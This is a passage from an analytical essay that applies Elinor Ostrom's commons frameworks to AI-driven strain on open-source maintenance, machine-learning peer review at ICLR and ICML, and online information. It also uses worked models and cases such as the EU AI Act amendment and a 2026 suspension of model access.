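The study contains little direct evidence about AI delegation because its data end on December 31, 2024, and most of the dedicated AI policies that Hora and colleagues found date from 2026. It does provide a baseline for well-staffed projects with corporate backing. The three projects were eight or nine years old when the data ended, so 265 changes is about ten per project per year. With 17 themes, each project averaged one change per theme roughly every 20 months. A small volunteer project might be slower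 because nobody has time to write rules, or faster because only two people need to agree.

Constitutional changes can take a long time. The Debian operating system began moving from its founder's leadership to annual elections in 1997, and Noori and colleagues describe a transition of several years. They also compared the first and latest governance documents of 637 projects and found that projects tend to add and refine roles over time, but two snapshots per project can't show how long each change took. They list burnout in the core team among the reasons for transitions like Debian's, so a flood of AI-written submissions might well prompt one, but only after the maintainers' attention had run out.

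Projects run by a single founder are an exception to the first premise, since the founder can rewrite any policy in an afternoon. Moving to an elected board makes a project more accountable but probably slows its later decisions. A constitutional choice therefore partly determines the speed of collective choice.

### The EU's postponement in doublings

Laws have exact dates, which makes them easier to compare with AI progress. The European Commission proposed amending the EU's AI Act in November 2025, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, reports that it postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products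 such as medical devices, itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* lists a delay from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. In Ostrom's terms, the amendment was a collective choice because it changed companies' duties without changing the EU's procedure for making laws.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Over *m* months, they would therefore grow by a factor of

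*2^(m / 3.6)*

In January 2026, METR (2026) had estimated longer doubling times of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 197 days for its whole data set. The table shows the growth factor for each doubling time.

| Period | Length | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 131 days | Every 197 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From proposal to amendment in force | About 8 months | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Postponement for AI in products | 12 months | 10 | 7 | 3.6 |
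| Postponement for stand-alone systems | 16 months | 22 | 13 | 5.6 |

At the most recent rate, if the best models could handle one-day tasks when the longer postponement began, their successors would handle 22-day tasks when it ended 16 months later. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But even a 10 percent error in the doubling time, in either direction, would put the 16-month growth factor between about 16 and 31 instead of at 22.

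The legal side of the comparison is harder to interpret because legislators chose the 16-month postponement, so it does not measure how slowly the EU makes rules. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, explains that the postponement gives the EU's standardization committee time to publish standards for how companies can comply. The law's duties were thus ready before the detailed rules beneath them, the reverse of the order that the second premise suggests.

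The amendment also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the ban applied from December 2, 2026, about four months after the amendment took effect. The same legislators used the same procedure to introduce this ban quickly and to delay another rule by more than a year. How quickly a rule takes effect may depend as much on how much legislators agree and how much detail the rule needs as on its level.

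### From longer tasks to more harm

A time horizon 22 times as long does not mean 22 times the ability, let alone 22 times the harm. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress also differs by type of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

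The harm to a software project depends on other quantities. Each week, its maintainers fall behind by

*S = N · k · h − H*

where *N* is the number of people submitting, *k* is how many patches each one sends, *h* is the hours of review per patch, and *H* is the hours that maintainers have. Time horizon does not appear in this formula, and a better model could move *S* either way. It might raise *k* because people can delegate more kinds of fix, or lower *h* because the patches are cleaner. Meanwhile *N* could triple without any progress in AI if a company made its existing agent free.

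The third premise concerns what happens to *S* while a group works out a rule. If *S* stays at 20 hours a week, the maintainers' backlog will be 80 hours after four weeks and 160 after eight. But if *S* starts at zero and grows by *g* hours every week, the backlog after *L* weeks is about *gL² / 2*. With *g* at 5, that is 40 hours after four weeks and 160 after eight. When *S* grows this way, working out the rule in half the time prevents three-quarters of the backlog.

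A backlog is mild damage, because maintainers can close every old submission at once and lose only the good ones. But a maintainer who quits may never come back, and some shared resources recover slowly even under good rules. The third premise is most convincing for losses like these. Groups that face them could first adopt a crude temporary rule, such as refusing new submissions, and work out a better one later.

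### Which level a model developer occupies

A company that makes a coding agent can affect thousands of projects with a single decision. For example, some agents automatically add a co-author line, which RustPython's maintainers forbid. Ostrom did not discuss anything like this, so placing such a company in her scheme takes some interpretation.

The company has no position in RustPython and no authority over its rules, so McGinnis's concept of *adjacent* action situations describes the relationship better. The outcomes of one situation can set the conditions under which people act in another, even when no one in the first has formal authority over the second. A product meeting at the company is adjacent to every project where someone uses the agent.

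For the agent's users, the level of rule-making depends on what the company decides. If they can turn the co-author line off, the company has changed what is easy to do, as a maker of chainsaws might. If its terms of use forbade removing the line and threatened to close the accounts of users who did, the company would have made a rule for them, which is a collective-choice decision. If the company decided whether an employer or each employee controls the setting, that decision would be close to constitutional, because it would determine who makes the rule.

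The optional setting could still matter most. Suppose five million people use the agent and 90 percent never open the settings. The company has then determined what 4.5 million people disclose about their use of AI. An analyst who looked only for rules would miss this effect, because the default contains no "must" and threatens no penalty.

This influence could also make rule-making faster. With one update, a developer could make every copy of its agent read a project's AI policy before submitting anything. Thousands of projects acting separately might take years to achieve the same result. But the maintainers who benefited would have no vote in the company, and the next update could remove the feature. The feature would also not cover agents built on free software, like the one in the matplotlib dispute.

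### AI as an aid to rule-making

People could use AI to write and monitor rules faster. The argument that AI outpaces institutions is usually based on the assumption that people make rules at a fixed speed. There is little direct evidence on how well AI does this work, but some of the tasks look suitable. For example, Noori and colleagues used language-processing software to extract roles, actions and words such as "must" and "may" from the governance documents of all 637 projects, which would have taken much longer by hand.

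Another promising use of AI is finding contradictions between rules. In each of the three projects that Qiu and colleagues studied, rules about what contributors must describe had appeared in at least nine files. The researchers warn that maintainers who update one file may leave related rules elsewhere out of date. An AI system could compare the files after every change, and a maintainer could quickly check any conflict it reported. It could also draft several versions of a disclosure rule and list which of last month's submissions each version would have excluded.

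Easier monitoring could make existing rules more effective, since even a small rise in the chance of punishment can make cheating not worth the risk. People would still have to check what the software flags, as they did at ICML, and projects would need to set aside time for this.

AI seems less likely to speed up agreement. European legislators took from November 2025 to May 7, 2026 to reach a political deal on the AI Act amendment, and faster drafting would probably have saved only a small part of that time. People also have to judge whether a rule is fair and worth its side effects. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations, a similarly open-ended task, and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models may improve at such tasks, but people bound by a rule may still want a say in it, however good the draft is.

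Faster drafting could even slow a group down. Noori and colleagues cite research which found that Wikipedia editors abandon a third of policy proposals, even though people had to write each one themselves. If anyone can produce a polished ten-page proposal in a minute, the members who read and debate proposals could become as overloaded as the maintainers who review patches. A project could limit this by requiring several established contributors to sponsor a proposal before the whole group discusses it, though newcomers would then find it harder to challenge the existing rules.

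## What predicts whether users will organize to protect shared knowledge

A group that can draft rules quickly may still never begin, because someone has to spend time negotiating them and everyone then has to accept limits. IAD can describe the negotiation, but it doesn't list the conditions under which people are willing to start one. Ostrom included such a list in the SES framework.

### The parts of the SES framework

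In *IAD and SES Dynamic Flows*, McGinnis and Ostrom (2010) admit that ecologists made a "telling" criticism of IAD, which is that analysts using it tend to treat the resource as an outside force. But fishing, for example, changes the stock of fish, which changes how people fish the next year.

*A General Framework for Analyzing Sustainability of Social-Ecological Systems* (Ostrom, 2009) therefore divides a system into four core parts and adds two kinds of surroundings. The right-hand column extends her scheme to a machine-learning conference, where researchers submit papers and others review them.

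| Part | Ostrom's examples | A machine-learning conference |
|---|---|---|
| Resource system | A park with its forests, wildlife and water | The pool of qualified reviewers |
| Resource units | Trees, animals, amounts of water | Hours of review |
| Governance system | The organizations that manage the park, and their rules | The organizers and their policies |
| Actors (originally "users") | People who use the park | Authors, reviewers, readers |
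| Social, economic and political settings | Markets, political stability | Employers that reward publication |
| Related ecosystems | Climate, pollution, flows in and out | Other conferences that need the same reviewers |

Ostrom lists 53 narrower variables under these parts and the interactions among them, and expects analysts to choose the ones that are relevant to their question.

McGinnis and Ostrom (2014), in *Social-ecological system framework*, describe later changes that make the framework easier to use outside fishing and forestry. The revision joins the two frameworks by putting IAD's action situation at the center. It also lets any part appear more than once, so a study of irrigation in New Mexico, for example, can count the canals and the aquifers beneath them as two resource systems. Finally, it adds technology to the outside settings that can cause shocks. An analyst can therefore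 record the release of a new AI model as an outside event, separately from which actors have access to it.

### Ten variables linked to self-organization

Ostrom explains why each of the ten variables makes users more or less likely to organize.

| Variable | Most favorable condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the system | Moderate | A vast territory is expensive to mark out and monitor, and a tiny one yields too little |
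| Productivity | Some visible scarcity | People see no need to manage a resource that looks abundant or is already exhausted |
| Predictability | High | Users can estimate what a rule would do |
| Mobility of units | Low | Trees are easier to observe and manage than wildlife |
| Collective-choice rules | Users can make and enforce their own rules | Agreements cost less to reach and to defend against outsiders |
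| Number of users | Usually small | Fewer people have to meet and agree |
| Leadership | Some users are enterprising and respected | They have often organized people before |
| Norms | Shared standards and trust | Agreements are easier to reach and need less monitoring |
| Knowledge of the system | Users understand the resource and how they affect one another | Organizing seems less costly |
| Importance to users | High | Otherwise the effort may not be worth it |

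Some of these effects have exceptions. A bigger group may do better when the work is demanding, such as guarding large community forests in India. Herders who face unpredictable conditions on small pastures may organize over a larger area, where good and bad patches even out.

The evidence also varies by predictor. For leadership, Ostrom cites a study of 48 irrigation systems in two Indian states, where having college graduates and influential elders among the users strongly favored organization. For knowledge, she cites Easter Island, where a fast-growing population may have misjudged how much it could take because the resource regrew slowly.

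The effect of each favorable condition depends on the others, so an analyst can't just count them. Ostrom (2000) argues in *Reformulating the Commons* that users who lack many of these conditions may still organize if they expect very large benefits. Whether users organize depends on how the conditions change the costs and benefits that each person expects.

### The decision condition

In the same paper, Ostrom sets out the comparison that each user *i* makes. *BOᵢ* is the net benefit the user expects from continuing under the old rules, and *BNᵢ* is the benefit expected under new ones. The incentive to change is

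*Dᵢ = BNᵢ − BOᵢ*

Against this, the user weighs three costs. *C1ᵢ* is the time and effort of devising and agreeing on the rules, *C2ᵢ* is the short-term cost of changing how one uses the resource, and *C3ᵢ* is the long-term cost of monitoring and maintaining the system. The user comes out ahead if

*Dᵢ > C1ᵢ + C2ᵢ + C3ᵢ*

If no user meets this condition, nothing changes. If some do, the result depends on how many must agree. In Ostrom's terms, a minimum coalition, *K*, is a smallest group of users whose agreement is enough to change the rules. New rules are feasible if every member of at least one such coalition would gain on balance.

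In an invented example, five research groups run a small workshop and consider a cap on submissions. Each group faces costs of 5 for agreeing on the cap, 3 for adjusting to it and 4 for monitoring it, or 12 in total. Group 5 submits far more papers than the others.

| Group | Old rules (*BO*) | New rules (*BN*) | Incentive (*D*) | After costs of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 18 |
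| 2 | 40 | 65 | 25 | 13 |
| 3 | 40 | 54 | 14 | 2 |
| 4 | 50 | 58 | 8 | −4 |
| 5 | 90 | 60 | −30 | −42 |

Groups 1, 2 and 3 can adopt the cap under majority rule, but it fails if four groups must agree. A volunteer who took over all the negotiating would reduce the total cost to 7, so Group 4 would gain 1 and the cap could pass. If AI made it easy to evade the cap by submitting papers under invented names, and monitoring costs rose from 4 to 7, Group 3 would lose 1 and the cap would no longer have a majority.

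A feasible rule may still be a bad one. Here the majority gains 33 and the other two groups lose 46. Ostrom warns that a winning coalition can impose losses on everyone else, and that enforcement takes far more resources when many people expect to lose.

The 2000 paper states that one member of coalition *K* who does not gain is enough to prevent new rules, which is too strong if another coalition could act instead. Ostrom (1998), in *Self-Governance and Forest Resources*, more carefully requires that the person belong to every minimum coalition. This still omits one kind of failure. When four of the five groups must agree, no single group belongs to every possible coalition, but the cap still fails because any four groups include Group 4 or Group 5.

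Meeting the condition does not guarantee action either. Everyone benefits from good rules, even people who did nothing to create them, so each member of a willing coalition may wait for the others to do the work. Perceived benefits and costs are also hard to measure, and the ten variables appeal to researchers in large part because they are easier to observe.

### What an epistemic commons contains

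An *epistemic commons* is the shared sources, practices and scrutiny that a community relies on to form accurate beliefs. Ostrom's ten variables come mostly from studies of natural resources, so applying them to an epistemic commons is an extrapolation. Ostrom gave some encouragement for this in 2000, when she listed the Internet as a common-pool resource and "information bits" among the units that people draw from such resources. She may have had limited network capacity in mind, since copying a bit leaves the original intact and her examples also include processing time on mainframe computers.

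The table suggests what the parts might be in two very different cases.

| | Peer review in machine learning | Public information online |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | Qualified reviewers and the procedures they follow | Websites, search tools, and the people who check and correct claims |
| **Units** | Hours of competent review | Hours of checking and correction |
| **Depletion** | Reviews become shallow, or papers get none | False claims stay up, and readers can't tell which sources to trust |

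Depletion can be temporary or lasting. Ostrom points out that a fishery can be congested for one season, but that overfishing can also destroy the stock that produces the fish. A conference with too many papers is congested only temporarily, because its reviewers will have new hours to give next year. But if reviewers stop volunteering, or if researchers who delegate their reading to AI never learn to judge a paper, the pool of capable reviewers shrinks.

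### How ICLR responded to AI-written papers and reviews

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the main machine-learning conferences. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR reports 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, or about four per reviewer.

The organizers had ruled in advance that authors and reviewers had to disclose any use of an LLM and remained responsible for whatever they submitted. ICLR based both rules on its existing code of ethics, so the code's penalties, including rejection, already applied.

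In November 2025, researchers complained publicly about AI-written papers and reviews at the ICLR conference. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that detection software classified 21 percent of the reviews as fully AI-generated. ICLR responded that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed LLM use and penalize reviewers for false claims and invented references. It would use detectors only to choose what people should check, and would act only if an area chair, who oversees the reviews of several papers, or a more senior chair found concrete evidence.

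The organizers ran two detectors on every review and, when both classified a review as entirely AI-generated, told area chairs, who then judged its quality. Reviewers who repeatedly submit low-quality reviews lose their place in future reviewer pools. For papers, the organizers used software that compared references with bibliographic databases and web search results. The software raised many false alarms, for instance over translated titles, so at least three people checked each flagged paper. The organizers rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and allowed authors to appeal.

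The penalties for papers were firmer than those for reviews, probably because it is much easier to prove that a reference was invented than that a reviewer outsourced their judgment. Ostrom describes the same difficulty in fisheries. A ban on catching pregnant females works well for lobsters, which carry their eggs visibly on the belly, but is harder to enforce for fish, whose eggs are internal.

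For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 papers, only one of which may lack an author qualified to review in return. About 20 percent of the 2026 submissions had no qualified author. A quarter of those were rejected without full review, and those that reviewers read were accepted at about half the rate of papers by program committee members. That quarter would be about 980 of the 19,525 submissions, but the retrospective reports only 779 rejections without full review for the whole conference. The two posts may define their totals differently.

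The organizers acknowledge that a newcomer can get around the cap by adding a qualified reviewer as an author, even if the reviewer contributed nothing. Ostrom describes a similar problem on Canada's west coast, where catch quotas led fishers to dump unwanted fish and misreport their catches. The government closed the fishery in 1995, then reopened it with transferable quotas in more than 50 sectors and a neutral observer on every ship. ICLR has no equivalent observers, who would have to watch people write their papers, but it asks researchers to report such authorship arrangements.

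ICLR now also requires reviewers to file an initial report written without AI. It asks those who then polish their reviews with an LLM to share everything they typed into it. If the final review differs substantially from the initial report, the organizers may reject all of the reviewer's own papers.

The caps did not prevent a surge in submissions. Hiemstra (2026), a researcher, posted a table listing 55,972 submissions to ICLR 2027. The count is unofficial and may include invalid submissions. If it is right, giving each paper as many reviews as in 2026, with the same workload per reviewer, would take about 52,000 reviewers. There might have been even more submissions without the caps. Still, the surge illustrates Ostrom's warning that users tend to organize only after they notice substantial scarcity, and that an outside shock can change a resource faster than they adapt.

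### The ten variables in two cases

The judgments below are interpretations. The peer review column is based on the record of ICLR and similar conferences, and the public information column is more speculative.

| Variable | Peer review in machine learning | Public information online |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the system | Mixed: very large, but each conference knows what it has received | Unfavorable: vast, with no clear boundary |
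| Productivity | Favorable: the shortage is obvious and review still works | Unfavorable: information looks abundant |
| Predictability | Mixed: fixed deadlines, but sudden jumps in submissions | Unfavorable: platforms and AI tools change often |
| Mobility of units | Unfavorable: reviewers divide their time among venues | Unfavorable: the people who check claims are scattered, and claims spread quickly |
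| Collective-choice rules | Favorable: organizers can change the rules each year | Mostly unfavorable: site owners set the rules |
| Number of users | Unfavorable: tens of thousands | Very unfavorable: billions |
| Leadership | Favorable: respected researchers run the conferences | Mixed: strong in some communities, absent overall |
| Norms | Mixed: a shared code of ethics, but frequent violations | Mixed: they differ from site to site |
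| Knowledge of the system | Favorable: many authors also review | Unfavorable: people rarely see how their posts affect what others believe |
| Importance to users | Favorable: jobs and grants depend on publication | Mixed: everyone needs it, but few depend on maintaining it |

A few organizers can adopt a rule for ICLR without a general vote, so its many researchers don't all have to agree. ICML, which banned some of its reviewers from using LLMs, worked in much the same way. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, the program chairs and several senior researchers came up with the idea for its two review policies, then surveyed past reviewers.

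At ICML, the group that must agree before a new rule is adopted, which Ostrom calls *K*, is tiny, and reaching agreement takes little effort. The number of users matters more for enforcement. ICML's organizers rejected 497 papers over violations of its LLM rules, but more than a fifth of the reviewers who were barred from using LLMs still told Dudík that they had used one.

Whether this counts as self-organization is debatable. The chairs publish in the same field, so they resemble village leaders more than a distant ministry. But ordinary reviewers have no vote, and an irrigation association that gave its members so little say would be an unusual example of self-government.

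The conferences also make authors contribute to peer review. ICML requires anyone who submits four or more papers to serve as a reviewer or in another role, and gives the top quarter of reviewers free registration. Open-source projects could try something similar, since they rarely use charges or rewards to deal with low-quality AI submissions.

ICLR also had reliable, easy-to-obtain indicators of the state of the resource, an advantage that Ostrom included in her earlier list of favorable conditions but that the ten variables capture poorly. ICLR publishes its reviews and discussions, and it credits this openness with letting researchers see problems that are visible only at scale. Outsiders can examine papers too. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with placeholder results or blanks, including one with the note "All values are simulated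 placeholder results". Shah cautions that such notes do not establish whether the authors ran the experiments, used AI or meant to deceive anyone.

ICLR shows that a community of this size can produce new rules, but one conference can't show which variables led it to do so. We would also need to study conferences and journals that faced a similar flood and did nothing.

Nearly all the variables make it less likely that users will organize to protect public information online. Ostrom reports that the prediction of collapse holds for very large, valuable, open-access systems whose users are diverse, don't communicate and fail to develop rules. The Internet as a whole fits most of this description. Suppose correcting a false claim takes an hour and is worth one cent to each of 100,000 readers. The correction is worth $1,000 in total, but the person who makes it gains one cent. Unless that person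 enjoys the work or cares about the readers, *Dᵢ* is far below the value of the hour.

This pessimistic conclusion applies to the Internet as a single system, but an analyst can choose a smaller one, such as an online encyclopedia or a specialist forum. These sites can have clear boundaries, experienced moderators and rules that their members write. The variables would predict a much better chance of organization there, though users could protect only their own site's pages.

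### Whether knowledge can be used up

Someone could object that none of this is a commons problem because people can't use up knowledge. A million people can read the same proof, and the Ostroms themselves classed knowledge as a public good. If AI helps people write more true things, the shared stock of knowledge should grow.

The usual reply is that people still have to find and check what is true, and their time is limited. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a journal that turned away a paper, possibly an excellent one, unread because its reviewers could not keep up with submissions. This did not harm existing knowledge, but the journal lacked the reviewer time needed to add to it.

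I find this reply convincing for peer review, where all the authors draw on the same reviewers.

The shared interest in protecting a resource is weaker for public information online, because a false article wastes only its readers' time. But readers all rely on the people who check claims and on a general sense of which sources deserve trust. Damage to that trust looks more like pollution than overfishing.

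Ostrom cites research that larger groups are more likely to provide a good that everyone can enjoy at once, because the cost stays about the same while more people can contribute. For example, one fact-check can serve ten readers or ten million. A huge audience may therefore make it easier to pay for fact-checkers, even though it makes it harder to agree on who may post what.

AI could also make scrutiny less scarce, because a tool that catches errors before submission saves reviewers work. ICLR offered authors free feedback from a Google tool before the 2027 deadline. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports survey results from an earlier trial at ICML. Among responding authors with theoretical results, 35.4 percent said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31 percent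 of those with experimental results said it had prompted new experiments. However, the announcement lists Google staff alongside the conference's chairs, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to respond.

If such tools become reliable enough, the capacity to check whether papers are correct may no longer be scarce, though the capacity to judge whether they matter still would be. ICLR treats correctness and significance as separate questions and regards significance as a matter of a community's taste. Nobody could read all 55,972 submissions, even if every one were flawless.

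### Where the variables fit badly

A forest's size and its number of users are separate variables, because adding villagers doesn't make the forest bigger. In peer review the two can grow together, because a new author may also be a new reviewer. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that submissions to the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence roughly doubled to nearly 29,000, while its program committee tripled to 28,000 people. By headcount, the supply of review grew faster than the demand for it. Whether the supply of competent review grew as fast depends on how many of the new members could recognize a flawed experiment.

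Mobility is also awkward to apply. Attention doesn't move on its own, but a reviewer can give an hour of it to any venue. If one conference asks less of its reviewers, another may use the time they save, much as one boat may catch the fish that another leaves. For public information, claims move the most, but they are a demand on people's attention rather than a unit of it.

Trust has no obvious units. McGinnis and Ostrom suggest treating an indivisible good as a single unit. This would keep trust within the framework, but an analyst would learn very little from the mobility of that one unit.

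The list also has a gap that affects natural resources as much as knowledge. McGinnis and Ostrom noticed in 2010 that none of the ten variables directly concerns the condition of infrastructure, such as the canals that carry water to a field. ICLR depends on the OpenReview website for submissions and reviews. During the 2026 discussions, someone exploited a flaw in the site and released the identities of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR then received reports of collusion, threats and harassment, including pressure on reviewers to change their scores. The organizers reset all scores to their values before authors replied, froze the discussions and assigned new area chairs. The conference had experienced leaders, a code of ethics and the power to make its own rules, but a fault in shared software still disrupted the whole review.

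## AI as infrastructure that a shared resource depends on

The OpenReview breach was a failure of shared infrastructure. *A Framework to Analyze the Robustness of Social-ecological Systems* (Anderies, Janssen and Ostrom, 2004) proposed a way to study such failures three years before the SES framework appeared. Its robustness framework has a separate category for *public infrastructure*, the shared physical and social means through which users reach and govern a resource.

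### The four parts and their links

The other three parts are the resource, its users, and the infrastructure providers, who collect money or labor and decide how to invest it in the infrastructure. In an irrigation system, the resource is the water source and the users are farmers. The infrastructure includes the canals, the rules for sharing water, and anything that makes those rules easier to enforce, such as trust. The provider might be a farmers' council or a government bureau. The same people can be both users and providers.

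*Design Principles for Robustness of Institutions in Social-Ecological Systems* (Anderies, Janssen and Ostrom 2003), an earlier draft of the paper, lists what can go wrong with each link between the parts.

| Link | In an irrigation system | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Users and resource | Farmers take water | Too much or too little arrives |
| Users and providers | Farmers vote for the council, pay it and check its work | Few take part, or some leave the paying to others |
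| Providers and infrastructure | The council builds and repairs canals and enforces rules | It invests too little, or enforcement is costly or corrupt |
| Infrastructure and resource | Canals change the supply of water | The works are ineffective |
| Infrastructure and the dynamics of use | Canals change how today's use affects later supply | Unintended consequences |
| Users and infrastructure | Farmers clear canals and watch one another | Nobody has a reason to do it |

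Analysts rarely study the last link because they overlook the work that users do to keep infrastructure running.

*External disturbances* come from outside the system. A flood may destroy a canal, or a new road may let farmers find better work in town. *Internal disturbances* are rapid reorganizations that begin within the system's parts. For example, farmers may disagree about what a water-sharing rule means and stop following it.

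A small group can cope well with the disturbances it knows. If all the farmers must turn up on the same day to repair the canal, they can easily see who is missing. Some simple systems of this kind in Asia survived until the end of the twentieth century.

Taiwan's farmers lost much of this involvement after the government agreed in 1993 to pay their irrigation fees. Farmers had paid these fees to 17 local irrigation associations, which looked after the local canals while the government ran the larger works. The government took over the fees after politicians argued that farmers were struggling. Farmers then became much less likely to volunteer and much less attentive to the canals. Maintenance declined steeply and the cost of water rose. One official said fewer and fewer farmers knew their own systems well.

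Anderies and colleagues blame the end of the fees. This may be too simple, because Taiwan's economy was also moving away from farming. Their own paper cites a study of 39 irrigation systems in Himachal Pradesh, India, some of which collapsed after farmers began to earn money elsewhere. Their explanation is still plausible, since people who pay a fee have a reason to ask what they get for it.

### Robustness, resilience and stability

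A system is *robust* if it keeps some desired characteristic despite fluctuations in its parts or surroundings. Someone has to choose the characteristic, since a canal system might keep a village fed through every drought but stop sharing water fairly during each one.

The ecologist Holling (1973) distinguished a system's *stability* from its *resilience*. Stability is the system's ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is its ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships among its parts.

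Holling's example is the spruce-fir forest of eastern Canada. The spruce budworm, an insect, is very rare there for long periods, then multiplies and devastates the mature fir. Six such outbreaks have occurred since the early 1700s. They stop the fir from crowding out the spruce and birch, so the forest is highly unstable but very resilient.

Anderies and colleagues prefer the term robustness for systems that people partly design, because designers have to weigh the benefits of protection against its drawbacks. They count a system as collapsed only if both the resource and the society using it collapse. If fishers ruin one bay and move to another, the wider system has not collapsed, though Anderies and colleagues would see the move as a sign that the fishers had adapted poorly to the first bay. Similar reasoning would apply to programmers who exhaust one project's maintainers and then send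 their agents to another project.

### How protection can create exposure

A robust design usually performs somewhat worse in normal conditions, but its performance drops less when something goes wrong. A farmer who buys a spare pump, for example, gets nothing for the money in years when the first pump works.

Anderies and colleagues warn that a small irrigation group may be so well adapted to a steady pattern of disturbances that it cannot handle a new one. In Bali, for example, temple priests coordinated irrigation among farmers who were their relatives. When the Indonesian government introduced new rice varieties and artificial fertilizers without understanding the local rules, water shortages and pest outbreaks followed.

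Holling reports that Watt found a similar pattern in thirty years of data on Canadian forest insects. Populations in areas with extreme weather fluctuated widely but could survive the extremes, while those in milder areas were steadier but much less able to survive an unusual year. These examples do not show that protection always reduces the ability to survive unusual conditions. Savings, for instance, help a family through almost any kind of trouble. The danger seems greatest when protection lets people stop practicing something they will need later.

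### A forum that relies on a commercial model

The following example extends the framework of Anderies and colleagues, who did not write about AI. Suppose volunteers run an online forum for people who repair old radios. The scarce resource is the moderators' time, which keeps the answers trustworthy, and the members are its users. An elected board provides the infrastructure, which consists of the website, the rules, and a subscription to a commercial AI model that screens new posts and searches old ones.

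The model lets the same moderators handle many more posts. If the forum grows to need all of this extra capacity, its moderators can no longer manage without AI, even if they are as skilled as ever.

Who pays for the model affects the link between members and the board. If members pay, they will probably complain when it removes good posts. If the AI company offers it free or a sponsor pays, members have less reason to ask how well it works, as happened in Taiwan after the government took over the fees.

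Maintenance is split between the company, which updates the model, and the board, which writes the instructions for what to remove. An update could change which posts the model removes even if nobody at the forum has changed a setting. To notice this, someone has to keep checking a sample of the model's decisions.

The model also changes how the forum's moderators learn about trouble. A surge of spam used to exhaust them, and they would then ask for stricter rules. If the model removes the spam without alerting them, they avoid the work but may not know the surge is happening.

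Members may also lose skills. They used to report bad posts, and a few could remember which old discussion had solved a particular fault. If AI does both jobs, newer members may never learn to do them. How fast these skills fade probably depends on the task. Most people can recognize spam after a year away, but recognizing that a confident answer about high-voltage wiring is dangerous takes more practice.

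Members who dislike the results can leave for another forum. The board can switch to another AI company fairly easily if it has kept copies of the posts, its instructions, and some test cases with known answers. Without these, switching is harder and the current company has more bargaining power over the price.

### Whether a private model can be public infrastructure

In the robustness framework, "public" describes what infrastructure does for a group, so the word can apply to a model that a company owns. Anderies and colleagues class Taiwan's irrigation associations as public infrastructure providers, even though these were corporations that farmers had organized.

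The forum's screening model therefore qualifies, because all the members depend on it to keep the forum usable. A member's personal chatbot does not, since losing it mainly affects that member. A research field in which half of the reviewers separately subscribe to the same model is a harder case. One outage would slow all the subscribers down at once, so the model has a shared function even though nobody set it up as a shared service. But no provider acts for these reviewers as a group, so they have nobody to take a collective complaint to.

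An AI company fits the role of provider less well than its model fits the role of infrastructure. The company collects money and decides how to invest it, but it does this for all its customers, and a radio forum is too small to influence it. The board fits the role of local provider better, with the company as a larger provider behind it. Taiwan's government was similarly the larger provider behind the local associations, except that farmers could vote for the government.

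The 2003 draft suggests that a fully engineered system, such as a computer network, may not need separate categories for the resource and the infrastructure. The forum needs them because its moderators may be ready to work when the model is down, or may have quit while the model is still working, and these problems require different responses.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government sent the company an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department.

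The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that the company could not verify its users' nationality at scale. The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a workaround.

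About two weeks later, Tech Policy Press reported that the department had let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic restored access more widely on July 1, after 19 days. According to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026), the department never explained the controls.

For a community using these models, the order was an external disturbance. According to Lawfare, it was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. A customer who had prepared for technical faults and price rises would probably not have prepared for this. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the government's later arrangements as a de facto licensing system, so further withdrawals would be less surprising.

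Public evidence on how users coped seems to consist mostly of individual accounts. In *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on a site for programmers, a developer describes moving work to Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, and says no project stalled. The account is weak evidence, because the developer reports using Fable for six days before the withdrawal but dates its release to only three days before.

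If the release date is right, the episode provides little evidence about long-term dependence, because three days is too short for people to lose skills. It is a better test of whether users can find a substitute, though an easy one because Anthropic's other models kept working. Losing every suitable model after years of relying on them would be a much harder test for a community.

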